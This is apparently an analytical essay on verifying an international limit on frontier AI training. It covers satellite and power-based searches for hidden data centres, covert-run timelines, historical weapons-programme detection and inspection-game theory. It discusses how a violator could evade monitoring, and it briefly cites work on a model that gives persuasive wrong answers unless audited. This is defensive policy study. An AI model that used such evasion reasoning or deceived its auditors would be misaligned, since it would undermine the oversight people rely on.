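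If that doesn't settle the matter, the inspector could ask for more information than the normal tests reveal. A test that returns only "pass" or "fail" reveals almost nothing about the developer's models. Letting it return a few kilobytes would help the inspector but could expose valuable algorithms. The inspected state has a legitimate reason to resist this, so its refusal is weaker evidence of guilt than refusing to let inspectors count its chips.

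A state might exploit this caution by committing many violations that each look ambiguous. To deter this, Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or full penalties imposed with some probability, but honest states would sometimes face these penalties too.

### Finding undeclared data centres from outside

False alarms are especially troublesome in a search for undeclared data centres, because inspectors have so many buildings to consider. The size of the smallest site they could find is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their threshold of 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e, "rests on a single open-research analysis". They think the analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but doesn't rule out detecting smaller ones.

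That analysis is Clymer's 2025 test of an image classifier, which missed four sites drawing 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test doesn't establish that detection becomes unreliable at exactly 10 megawatts, because none of the missed sites drew between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. A classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The perfect record above 10 megawatts is also limited evidence, because even 30 detections out of 30 would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 90%.

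Koopmanschap and Barten support the threshold with a separate argument about cooling. A site with 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and typically needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where such equipment would look out of place. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre container. It is therefore plausible that detectability drops somewhere around 10 megawatts, but this argument is not an estimate of detection probability.

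Inspectors also have to know where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch AI, using public sources and concentrating on the largest sites, had located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". Ten sites of 50 megawatts each could hold about 500,000 H100e, more than the largest training run of December 2026 would need for a year if the trend held.

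Suppose one undeclared data centre is among a million buildings. A satellite search has a 90% chance of flagging it but also flags 1% of ordinary buildings. Inspectors would have about 10,000 false leads, and each lead would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of being the right one. If they also had electricity records that independently flagged 80% of data centres and 1% of other buildings, and investigated only buildings flagged by both, they would have about 100 false leads. The chance of flagging the real site would fall from 90% to 72%, which seems a reasonable trade-off for making the search feasible.

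Koopmanschap and Barten call the satellite and power evidence independent, but that seems too optimistic. Both signals weaken as a site gets smaller, so a small data centre is likely to escape both. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw a lot of power and produce a lot of heat, so they could cause false alarms in both. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. A foreign inspector would also need utilities to cooperate in order to get electricity records.

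Because of these weaknesses, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and visits to suspect sites only as supplements to their six layers. They still consider these methods useful, because a state that tries to evade them may have to involve more people. Suppose satellites have a 30% chance of revealing a covert project and whistleblowers have a 40% chance, for a combined 58%. The state could eliminate the satellite risk by employing 200 more people, each with a 0.2% chance of reporting the project. The chance of a whistleblower would then rise to 60%, making detection slightly more likely than before.

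## How long covert training takes and how fast it can be detected and stopped

Detecting a covert project can deny the violator its benefit only if other states still have time to stop it. That depends on how long the project takes, how long inspectors need to find it, and how long other states take to act.

### The length of a training run

The length of a run follows from its size and the number of chips:

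days = total FLOP / (number of chips × useful FLOP per chip per day)

An H100 at full speed performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so at 40% of that speed it performs about 3.46 × 10¹⁹. Consider a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is twice the size of Grok 4's and the level at which the loosest of the proposed bans begins. On 100,000 H100s it would take:

10²⁷ / (100,000 × 3.46 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 289 days

The run would take 58 days with 500,000 chips and almost eight years with 10,000. These figures could easily be off by a factor of two or more. If the project used 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed, 100,000 chips would finish in 145 days. If it spread those 100,000 chips over many small sites and got only a quarter of the usual efficiency, the run would take more than three years.

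The eight-year run needs about 79,000 chip-years of work, so whether it finishes on time also depends on how long the chips last. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its *AI 2040* scenario suggested that most chips break after about five years of use. If chips last five years on average, 10,000 of them will provide only 50,000 chip-years, and the project will never finish unless it can replace them. If 5% fail each year, it will finish after about ten years. One American supercomputing centre replaced fewer than 0.5% of its Nvidia chips a year because of faults, and at that rate failures would hardly delay the run.

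### Detection as a monthly rate

The simplest model gives inspectors the same chance of finding the project in every month that it runs. If they find projects at a rate of *m* per month, the chance of finding one in a short interval Δ is *m*Δ. The chance of missing it in every interval for *t* months is (1 − *m*Δ)^(*t*/Δ), which approaches e^(−*mt*) as the intervals get shorter. So:

chance of detection by month *t* = 1 − e^(−*mt*)

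The average time to detection is 1/*m*. If this is 12 months, inspectors have an 8% chance of finding a project in any given month and find half of all projects within about eight months.

Other states also need time to confirm the finding, agree on a response and carry it out. If this takes *R* months and the run takes *T* months, inspectors must find the run by month *T* − *R*, and the chance of timely detection is 1 − e^(−*m*(*T* − *R*)). When *R* is longer than *T*, the chance is zero. The table assumes a response time of two months.

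| Chips | Length of a 10²⁷ FLOP run | Chance of detection before it ends | Chance of detection in time to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 58 days | 15% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 289 days | 55% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 8 years | Over 99% | Over 99% |

In the first row, other states would be too late to stop the run even if inspectors found it on its first day. Any project with more than about 475,000 H100s could finish a run of this size within two months. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 47,500 would be enough.

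Better monitoring cannot help stop the 58-day run until states can respond in less than 58 days. For the 289-day run, better monitoring helps more than a faster response. Halving the average time to detection from 12 months to six would raise the chance of stopping the run from 47% to 71%, whereas an instant response would raise it only to 55%. A slow response would still greatly reduce the chance, from 47% to 25% if states needed six months.

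The violator may also speed up once it suspects that inspectors are close. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between states that hide a weapons programme and states that sprint openly for a bomb. They note that a hiding state may start to sprint if it fears exposure. Suppose a covert run on 100,000 chips has 100 days left when the state learns that inspectors have found it. If the state can openly add 400,000 of its lawful chips and use them efficiently, it will finish in 20 days. A response that takes two months would then come far too late, although it would have been in time on the original schedule. An agreement therefore has to consider the lawful chips that a violator could seize as well as the ones it has hidden.

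Inspectors gain time if they can detect preparations, because a project has to acquire chips and a building to put them in before training starts. If these preparations take a year and carry the same monthly risk of detection, the chance of stopping the run rises from zero to 63% for the 58-day run and from 47% to 80% for the 289-day run. But a state that expects an agreement can prepare before it takes effect, when nobody has a right to inspect.

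### Why the rate would not stay constant

A larger project should be easier to find in any given month, but it also finishes sooner. If the monthly detection rate is proportional to the number of chips, these effects cancel out. Five times as many chips raise the rate fivefold but cut the run to a fifth of its length, so the chance of detection before the run ends stays at 55%. Larger projects still have an advantage because they leave other states less time to respond. If a response takes two months, the chance of stopping a run is 54% for 10,000 chips, 47% for 100,000 and zero for 500,000.

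The true relationship is probably less regular. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which implies about 13 megawatts for 10,000 and 650 for 500,000. They cite an estimate that the world had around 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, so a covert site with 10,000 chips would resemble many lawful ones, while a site with 500,000 would resemble far fewer. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site with 100,000 H100e difficult to conceal. The smallest site that intelligence agencies could find depends on how well they combine their methods, which Koopmanschap and Barten say is hard to judge from public information.

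A violator could use several smaller sites instead of one large one, which would weaken evidence from satellite images and power use. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and records of who holds each chip could still work. They add that suppliers' documents might expose a hidden data centre, because it needs many specialised components besides chips. The detection rate may therefore depend more on how many people know about the project than on the size of its buildings.

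Suppose 300 people know about the project, and each has a one in 300 chance per year of exposing it. The average time to detection is then 12 months, the figure used above. With only 50 such people, it would be six years, and the chance of stopping the 289-day run would fall from 47% to about 10%.

The rate could also rise as a project gets older. Another reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion expects untracked chips to become scarcer during a long pause. As leaders and staff change, more people have a chance to change their minds or leak, and intelligence agencies accumulate evidence. Hiding chips may also come to seem more outrageous as the agreement becomes established.

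On the other hand, a project's staff may get better at keeping the secret. If the monthly rate changes, the formula uses the sum of the monthly rates in place of *mt*. Suppose the rate starts at one in six per month and halves every six months. The sum never exceeds about 1.44, so inspectors would never find about 24% of such projects. If the rate stayed constant, however low, inspectors would eventually find every project.

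Differences between projects can produce a similar pattern even if nobody gets better at hiding. If half of covert projects are careless, with an average time to detection of four months, and half are careful, with an average of 20 months, the overall average is 12 months. But 99% of the projects that go undetected for two years are careful ones. Inspectors who still used the 12-month average at that point would underestimate how much longer the remaining projects would take to find.

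### What past weapons programmes suggest

No state has been caught running a covert AI project in violation of a treaty, so nobody can measure *m* directly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to verify limits on AI research, including methods for identifying covert projects, but it ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits, not by measured detection rates. Past nuclear and biological weapons programmes offer some evidence of how long states have kept large projects secret.

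| Programme | Began | Exposed | Main source of exposure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | A defector and inspections after the Gulf War | 9 years |
| Soviet biological weapons under Biopreparat | 1973 | 1989 | A defector | 16 years |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2000 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group | 2 years |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | About 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence agencies | 3 years |
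| Syria's reactor at al-Kibar | About 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence | 6 years |

The starting dates are approximate. For example, satellite images suggest that some work at Fordow took place years before 2006, but Iran gave a later date. The Soviet delay would be 14 years if counted from 1975, when the treaty banning biological weapons took effect.

Routine inspections of declared sites did not expose any of the five. Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards, but according to Allison and Herzog these largely missed its extensive secret programme, which was discovered only after a war that Iraq had started for other reasons. Outsiders had an earlier warning of the Soviet programme when anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments did not learn the scale of the programme until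 the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain ten years later. Human sources therefore seem at least as important as sensors, which fits Baker and colleagues' emphasis on whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart also rate human intelligence as highly feasible within a year.

The average delay in the table is 7.2 years. If the five programmes were a random sample with a constant detection rate, the 90% confidence interval for the true average would be about four to 18 years. The next table applies different average delays to the 10²⁷ FLOP run, again assuming a two-month response.

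| Average time to detection | Chance of stopping the 289-day run | Chance of stopping the eight-year run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 92% | Over 99% |
| 12 months | 47% | Over 99% |
| 3 years | 19% | 92% |
| 7.2 years | 8% | 66% |

At the historical average, inspectors would probably catch the slow project but miss the fast one. The nuclear programmes in the table were slow enough that discovery after several years still left time to interfere with them. Iraq had not built a bomb after nine years, Natanz and Fordow had not started enriching uranium when they were exposed, and Israel bombed the Syrian reactor before it operated. The Soviet biological programme, by contrast, had produced weapons long before 1989. A ten-month covert training run would leave inspectors much less time to discover it than any of the nuclear programmes did.

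The historical average may be too pessimistic. The dates show when each programme became public, and foreign governments sometimes knew earlier. Western officials said in 2009 that they had been watching Fordow for several years. Inspectors under an AI agreement would also start with chip counts and access to data centres, whereas inspectors had no comparable access to the hidden sites in the table.

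Allison and Herzog think undetected nuclear proliferation was unlikely for much of the period after the Cold War, because bomb material is hard to acquire and the plants that make it are large. Monitoring has also improved, but they find that improvements in detection tend to come in bursts after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme led to broader inspection rights, and revelations about Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network led to better analysis of trade data. If AI verification developed the same way, the first covert project would face inspectors who had not yet learned from a failure.

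Allison and Herzog also modelled the race between concealment and detection. They give the world's detection capability a starting score of 50 and proliferators' ability to evade it a score of 20, then assume that AI improves evasion quickly while detection advances in steps. In their simulations, detectors may lose their lead. The scores have no natural unit, and Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to organise the problem, not as a forecast. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a detection rate measured in one decade will hold in the next.

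The record's most serious flaw is that it omits programmes nobody found. Baker points out that the public would not know about a sufficiently well-kept secret, and that governments have reasons to spread false information about their own and others' weapons programmes. Some secrets emerge only because a state decides to reveal them. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before its president disclosed them in 1993. Adding one programme that ran for 20 years without discovery would raise the estimated average from 7.2 years to about 11, and adding two would raise it to about 15.

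A signal can also remain unexplained. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the South Atlantic that resembled a nuclear explosion. Baker describes the evidence as mixed on whether a party to the 1963 test ban was responsible. The satellite registered the flash within seconds, but the governments concerned never agreed on a finding that anyone could act on.

Historical response times are even less encouraging. Israel obtained photographs from inside the Syrian reactor in March 2007 and bombed it about six months later. That was fast, and it was the work of one determined government that did not wait for the UN Security Council. After Natanz was exposed in August 2002, the Security Council took more than four years to impose its first sanctions on Iran. Responding to a covert AI project within two months would therefore require states to agree on most of the response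 in advance.

### From one run to breakout

A state may need more compute than a single large run uses to gain the forbidden capability, because some runs fail and developers also need experiments. If a covert project needed ten times the compute of its final run, in line with OpenAI's spending in 2024, it would take 19 months instead of 58 days with 500,000 H100s, and eight years with 100,000. If detection took 12 months on average and the response took another two, the chance of stopping the project with 500,000 H100s would rise from zero to 76%.

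That is probably too favourable to the inspector, because a state could do many of the experiments before the agreement or as part of lawful research. The 58-day and 19-month figures are better read as the ends of a range.

The most detailed public estimate of how long a whole covert project would take comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In one branch, a Chinese covert project has about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100e and uses roughly half of its share for AI research. A reader of that branch inferred that the project would be expected to reach superintelligence in about 2044, some 14 years after the pause takes full effect.

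The same reader was baffled that the covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially when the agreement would make almost all new algorithms public. In the scenario's branch without an agreement, companies reach superintelligence in 2031, only about a year after the pause would have begun. The group replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has far less of it than an ordinary one.

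A rule of thumb in Larsen's list of further research shows how much this could matter. The group's best guess is that with a tenth of the compute, an intelligence explosion would go six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Suppose the leading company without an agreement would have had 25 million H100e. The covert project has a fiftieth of that. If the rule holds for larger reductions too, the project would be slower by a factor of:

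6^(log₁₀ 50) ≈ 21

The ends of the interval give factors of about 8 and 34, so a year's work would take the covert project between about 8 and 34 years. A figure of 14 is within the range that the group's assumptions allow, but the width of that range shows how uncertain the figure is, even if the rule can be extended this far.

The result depends heavily on the number of chips. The group's median estimate of what China could divert is 1.5 million H100e, three times the number in this branch. By the same rule, tripling the chips would make the project about 2.4 times as fast, cutting it from 14 years to six. Astral Codex Ten reports that even a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need "somewhere north of a decade". That share would be three million H100e, six times the number in this branch, and under the rule the project would take only three and a half years. The two estimates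 are hard to reconcile unless much of the time is spent on work that extra chips would not speed up.

The most obvious way for the project to go faster is to use leaked algorithms. To limit this, the scenario emphasizes adding chips, and the group also wants regulators to steer companies towards improvements that are hard to transfer, such as methods that work only with a great deal of compute. Critics doubt that regulators could do this. One critic thought government oversight would slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, because officials would struggle to tell which papers mattered and would have many other disputes to settle.

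If a modest improvement in algorithms cut the compute needed for a covert run to a third, 100,000 chips would finish it in 96 days instead of 289. Assuming detection takes 12 months on average and the response takes two more, the chance of stopping the run would fall from 47% to 9%. Algorithms would keep improving during a long pause, so covert runs would keep getting shorter.

A covert project might also start with better AI systems than the scenario assumes. If the agreement came after AI had begun to automate AI research, the violator could already run AI researchers on its hidden chips. A state could also steal a finished model and skip the 10²⁷ FLOP training run, in which case inspectors would have to detect the theft or find the chips running the model. Larsen writes that the plan depends to some extent on governments eventually agreeing on whether anyone can steal a model's weights,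 the numbers that make up a trained model. He also wants better limits on how much a covert project could gain through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The group does not expect a covert project to survive until 2044, and thinks inspectors would very likely detect one of this size. In the scenario, inspectors are confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and better ways to check what chips are doing. One member of the group sees about a two-thirds chance of such lie detectors if AI development pauses at the level of top human experts. A critic of the plan who is less worried about covert projects thinks espionage alone would have a better than 70% chance of exposing one. If that meant 70% within ten years, the average time to detection would be about eight years, close to the historical figure.

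If detection takes 7.2 years on average, as it has historically, and the response takes two months, other states would have an 85% chance of stopping a project that needed 14 years, a 55% chance if it needed six years, and a 37% chance if it needed three and a half. The group's optimism about detection is therefore reasonable if its estimate of the project's length is right, but that estimate depends on a rule about the effect of compute that nobody has been able to test at this scale.

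## The detection odds needed to deter, and how to use limited inspections

An 85% chance that other states will stop a covert project may not be enough to deter it, and a 37% chance may be more than enough, depending on what the violator would gain and lose. Economists have analysed crime this way since Gary Becker's work of 1968. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarises Becker's idea that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment.

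### The basic threshold

Suppose that cheating makes a state better off by *g* than complying if nobody detects it, and worse off by *L* if somebody does. If the detection probability is *p*, the state can expect cheating to bring it (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* on average. Complying is at least as good when that amount is zero or less, which means:

*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*)

| Loss if detected | Detection probability needed | What might happen to the violator |
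|---|---|---|
| *L* = 4*g* | 20% | Lasting sanctions that cost far more than the project could bring |
| *L* = *g* | 50% | Sanctions about as costly as success would be valuable |
| *L* = *g*/100 | 99% | Others shut the project down, and the state loses only what it spent |

The last row is close to pure deterrence by denial. If a state loses almost nothing from a failed attempt, it will try unless it is nearly certain to fail.

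The IAEA's planning levels of 90%, 50% and 20% would deter states whose *L* is at least *g*/9, *g* and 4*g* respectively. No single level suits every state, because states differ in what they would gain from a bomb and how much sanctions would hurt them. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) reports that when IAEA administrators tried to use one level anyway, the American statistician Carl Bennett said they wanted "a technical solution of a political problem".

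The threshold assumes, among other things, that the state cares only about the average result. If the state minds losses twice as much as it values equal gains, the 50% threshold in the middle row falls to 33%. If it minds losses only half as much as it values equal gains, perhaps because its leaders expect to lose power anyway, the threshold rises to 67%.

Deterrence also depends on what the state believes the odds of detection are. If inspectors have a 40% chance of detecting a violation but the state believes the chance is 15%, the state will cheat even when *L* is 4*g*. An inspector may therefore gain more from demonstrating its methods than from improving them in secret.

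Deterrence also depends on how likely punishment is once inspectors detect a violation. If other states punish only half of detected violations, and a violator keeps its gain whenever it goes unpunished, the detection probability needed doubles, to 40% when *L* is 4*g* and 100% when *L* equals *g*. When *L* is *g*/100, even perfect detection isn't enough to deter.

Late detection has a similar effect. If the violator has already secured its gain *g* and then incurs a penalty *F*, its net loss is *F* − *g*, and the threshold becomes *g*/*F*. A penalty smaller than the gain then deters nobody, which is the main difficulty when the gain is a decisive strategic advantage.

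An inspector rarely knows *g* and *L*. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) models a country that is unsure which of three types its treaty partner is: one that will violate regardless, one that will comply regardless, or one that will comply only under threat of detection. Inspections can deter only the third type. If a government gives these types probabilities of 10%, 70% and 20% respectively, even perfect deterrence would reduce the chance of a violation only from 30% to 10%. The paper also derives conditions under which it is best not to verify at all.

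### When the inspector has a choice

So far the detection probability has been fixed, but inspectors also decide how often to inspect. Suppose an inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 unit and always exposes a violation in time to prevent the harm, while an undetected violation lowers it by 10 units. For the state, *g* is 1 and *L* is 4.

| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
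| Inspector inspects | Inspector −1, state 0 | Inspector −1, state −4 |
| Inspector stays home | Inspector 0, state 0 | Inspector −10, state +1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the state complies and the inspections waste money. If the inspector then stops, the state violates the limits, which gives the inspector a reason to start again. In the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour), both act unpredictably.

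Each side's probability has to leave the other indifferent between its two options. If the inspector inspects with probability *x*, a violation brings the state (1 − *x*) − 4*x* on average, which is zero when *x* is 20%. If the state violates with probability *y*, staying home costs the inspector 10*y*, which equals the cost of an inspection when *y* is 10%. In general, with an inspection cost *c* and a harm *h*:

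inspection probability = *g* / (*g* + *L*)

violation probability = *c* / *h*

The 10% can also describe the inspector's uncertainty about a state that has already decided what to do, so this makes sense even if no government chooses at random.

### The paradox of penalties

The penalty *L* appears only in the formula for inspections. If states agree on harsher sanctions that raise *L* from 4 to 9, the inspector cuts its inspection rate from 20% to 10%, and the state still violates 10% of the time. The share of violations that go undetected rises from 80% to 90%. In this paradox of penalties, a heavier penalty should deter the state more, but the inspector responds by inspecting less to save money, and the two effects cancel out.

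Agarwal and colleagues find the same pattern in the training of AI models. One model answers questions and may gain from a persuasive but wrong answer, while another decides whether to audit it. In equilibrium, heavier punishment for wrong answers makes audits less frequent, but the rate of wrong answers depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs.

Lowering the inspector's costs or improving its instruments does reduce violations in this game. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the violation rate from 10% to 5%. If an inspection exposed a violation only half the time, the inspector would have to inspect 40% of the time to keep the state indifferent between complying and violating, and the violation rate would be 20% instead of 10%.

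Laboratory experiments support only half of the paradox. In 2009, Heiko Rauhut and Marcel Junker published two experiments in which people played inspectors and potential offenders. Heavier punishments led to fewer inspections, as the theory predicts, but also to fewer offences, which it does not predict. Rauhut and Junker attribute this to the limits of people's strategic reasoning. Governments may not reason their way to the equilibrium either, even though they have more time and advisers than experimental subjects. Agarwal and colleagues add that players who adjust their strategies gradually need not converge on it.

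The paradox also assumes that inspectors save money by not inspecting. But Avenhaus and Krieger treat the number of inspections as fixed, because an organisation such as the IAEA receives an agreed budget for them. If its inspectors use the whole budget whatever the penalty, heavier penalties do deter. The paradox is a greater concern for a government that decides how much to spend on monitoring a rival, especially over a long and costly pause.

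### A few inspections over many months

An inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that could be nuclear tests, has to decide when to use those inspections. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, modeled this problem as a game for the RAND Corporation. In the basic version, the state can violate once, and the inspector catches it only by inspecting at that moment. The state sees every inspection and knows how many are left.

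Write *V*(*n*, *m*) for the state's expected gain when *n* periods and *m* inspections remain, and let *g* and *L* both be 1. If no inspections remain, the state can violate safely and *V* is 1. If the inspector can inspect in every remaining period, the state complies and *V* is 0. In between, the current period has four possible results for the state:

| | State waits | State violates |
|---|---|---|
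| Inspector inspects | *V*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) | −1 |
| Inspector does not inspect | *V*(*n* − 1, *m*) | +1 |

This is a recursion, because the solutions for shorter games supply the entries for longer ones. In the smallest interesting case, the inspector has one inspection for two months. Suppose the state waits in the first month. If the inspector uses the inspection then, the state can violate safely in the second month and gain 1, but if the inspector saves it, the state gains nothing.

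Suppose the inspector inspects in the first month with probability *x*. The state gains *xg* on average if it waits and (1 − 2*x*)*g* if it violates at once. The two are equal when *x* is one third, so the state expects to gain a third of *g*. By similar reasoning, the state violates in the first month with a probability of one third.

Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution. With C(*n*, *i*) for the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*, the state's expected gain, as a share of *g*, is:

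*V*(*n*, *m*) = C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0)(*L*/*g*)ᵐ + C(*n*, 1)(*L*/*g*)ᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(*n*, *m*)]

The table applies this to a year divided into months.

| Inspections in the year | Expected gain if *L* = *g* | Expected gain if *L* = 4*g* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% of *g* | 69% of *g* |
| 3 | 55% | 22% |
| 6 | 18% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 1.4% | Less than 0.01% |

The three inspections in the second row don't fully deter the state, even though they give a 25% chance of an inspection in an average month and the basic threshold is only 20% when *L* is 4*g*. The state can wait until the inspector has used up the quota and then violate without risk. Avenhaus and Krieger prove that no inspection schedule completely deters a state able to watch the inspections, and that such a state always expects to gain more than one that has to fix its plans in advance.

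Negotiators could avoid the problem by agreeing on a frequency of inspections instead of a quota, an extension of the model that von Stengel suggests. If a public random draw gave each month an independent 20% chance of an inspection, the state would never know that it was safe from inspection. An average of 2.4 inspections a year would deter a violation that three inspections under a quota would not. The missile treaties all used annual quotas, so an AI agreement modeled on them would have the same weakness. A quota also works if the state can't see when the inspector uses it, for example because the inspector samples stored records without saying which ones.

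Dresher's assumption that a violation leaves no trace often understates the inspector's chances. Chips removed in March would still be missing at an inspection in June, and a ten-month training run could be detected at any inspection during those ten months. The model fits short violations better, such as forbidden work that takes a few hours on declared chips and leaves no record.

A state might also commit many violations. In von Stengel's game, a state can divert nuclear material in several steps, with the largest reward for the step that completes a bomb. The inspector doesn't know how many steps have already succeeded, which would normally make the game much harder to solve. But if the penalty for each step is proportional to the reward at stake, the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on that number.

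The schedule changes greatly if the game continues after a detection. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis consider a polluter who can dump one truckload of toxic waste in a river each day. An inspector who catches the polluter imposes a fine for that load, but the polluter can dump again the next day. If the inspector has one inspection for 20 days and the fine is twice the cost of legal disposal, the inspector should use it on the first day with a probability of one in two. In Dresher's version, where the state violates only once, that probability is one in 21.

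### Announcing the odds in advance

Dresher treated the game as one in which the inspector's loss always equals the state's gain. In 1966, the mathematician Michael Maschler pointed out that this misrepresents the inspector, who would rather see a state comply than catch it cheating. Maschler then considered an inspector that announces its inspection probabilities in advance and has to keep to them.

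In the two-by-two game above, the inspector would announce that it will inspect slightly more than 20% of the time, so the state does better by complying every time. The inspector's average loss falls from 1 unit to about 0.2, and the violation rate falls from 10% to zero. The paradox of penalties also disappears. If *L* rises to 9, the inspector can announce 10% and lose only about 0.1 units on average, and the state still complies.

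The inspector announces only the odds and keeps the dates secret. Ferguson and Melolidakis note that an inspector can reasonably publish its strategy this way, while the state cannot. Von Stengel explains that a state with a legal duty to comply can hardly announce how often it will cheat.

When inspections can run out, an announcement helps less. The two-month game shows this when *L* equals *g* and a detected violation does the inspector half as much harm as an undetected one. Without an announcement, the state violates in the first month with a probability of two thirds, and the inspector's expected loss is two thirds of the harm from an undetected violation. If the inspector announces a one-third probability of inspecting in the first month, the state complies for as long as the inspection remains unused. But if the inspector uses it in the first month, the state violates in the second,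 so the inspector's expected loss falls only to one third of that harm. The state's expected gain is the same in both cases.

The promise is hard to keep because every inspection looks like wasted money once the state complies. An inspector who quietly skips a few saves money until the state notices. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" or similar device whose odds the state can verify. Two governments could do the same with a random draw that both can check and a treaty that obliges the inspector to carry out every inspection the draw selects.

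### Tests that can accuse an honest state

In the games above, inspectors never accuse an honest state, but chip counts and power measurements do produce false alarms. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) allows for such errors by treating inspection as an extension of statistical testing, in which the state chooses whether to cheat and the inspector chooses the test.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. If a false alarm costs an honest state *f* and happens with probability *α*, the state no longer compares cheating with zero but with −*αf*. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, derive the condition under which a state that knows the test will comply. In the notation used here, it is:

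*p* ≥ (*g* + *αf*) / (*g* + *L*)

If *L* is 4*g* and *f* is 2*g*, a false-alarm probability of 5% raises the threshold only from 20% to 22%, but one of 50% raises it to 40%.

Avenhaus and Krieger argue that inspectors can't fix the false-alarm probability by convention, as researchers in medicine and biology usually do, because false alarms have serious consequences for both sides. In Avenhaus and Okada's model, the inspector accepts just enough false alarms to make the state comply.

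That number depends heavily on the penalty. Suppose, for example, that the inspector wants to deter a diversion of 56,000 H100e in the invented country whose chip balance had a standard error of 28,000 H100e, and that an honest state loses half of *L* from a false alarm.

| Loss if detected | Lowest false-alarm probability that deters | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| *L* = 4*g* | 0.2% | 20% |
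| *L* = *g* | 2.4% | 51% |
| *L* = *g*/100 | 69% | 99% |

If penalties are severe, the inspector can deter cheating and still demand strong evidence before accusing anyone, so honest states are almost never accused. The same equipment deters under trivial penalties only if the inspector accuses honest states more than two thirds of the time, which no agreement would survive. States that want few false accusations therefore need either substantial penalties or much better measurements.

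Avenhaus and Okada also ask when the inspector should raise an alarm. If the timing doesn't matter to either side, the inspector can wait until the end and use all the evidence. If early detection is worth more and the game has no fixed end, the inspector can compare tests using only the average time until an alarm when the state is honest and when it is cheating. For the cumulative sum test described earlier, these averages were 84 years for an honest state and about two years for a cheating one.

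A model can also account for timeliness by letting the violator's gain grow until detection. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a state that would gain a fixed amount *d* per period from a violation until it is detected, and then incur a penalty *b*. The state complies if the average time to detection is less than *b*/*d*.

In one of their examples, the inspector makes a full check at the end of the last of four periods and can add one surprise inspection after the first, second or third. If the periods are quarters of a year and the surprise inspection always comes in the middle of the year, a violator can count on six months before detection. If the inspector instead picks the three dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, the average delay is 5.5 months whether the violation starts at the beginning of the year or just after one of the first two dates. If it starts any later, the year-end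 check catches it sooner. The improvement is small, but it requires no extra inspections and would deter a state whose penalty equals 5.7 months of gains, which the fixed date would not. The inspector doesn't need to know *b* or *d* to use these probabilities.

A covert training run fits this model poorly, because most of its benefit may come only when it finishes. *Timely inspection and deterrence* sets a critical time for such cases, after which detection no longer serves the agreement's purpose. The critical time plays the same role as the response window. In the simplest version, periods and the critical time are both one month, so only an inspection in the month of the violation counts, and the basic threshold applies to the chance of that inspection.

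### Dividing inspections between states

An inspector responsible for two states must decide whether to divide its effort between them. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* shows that the answer depends on how the chance of detection rises with effort. Suppose the whole budget gives a 50% chance of detecting a violation in one state, and each state's threshold is 20%.

If half the budget gives a 35% chance of detection, the inspector should divide the budget equally between the two states, which will deter both. Random sampling of chips usually works like this, because the first few hundred checks add the most. But if half the budget gives only a 10% chance, perhaps because a small team can't search a large data centre properly, dividing it deters neither state. The inspector should then choose one state at random and spend the whole budget there. Each state faces a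 25% chance of detection, as long as neither learns which one was chosen before deciding whether to cheat.

### Covert adversaries

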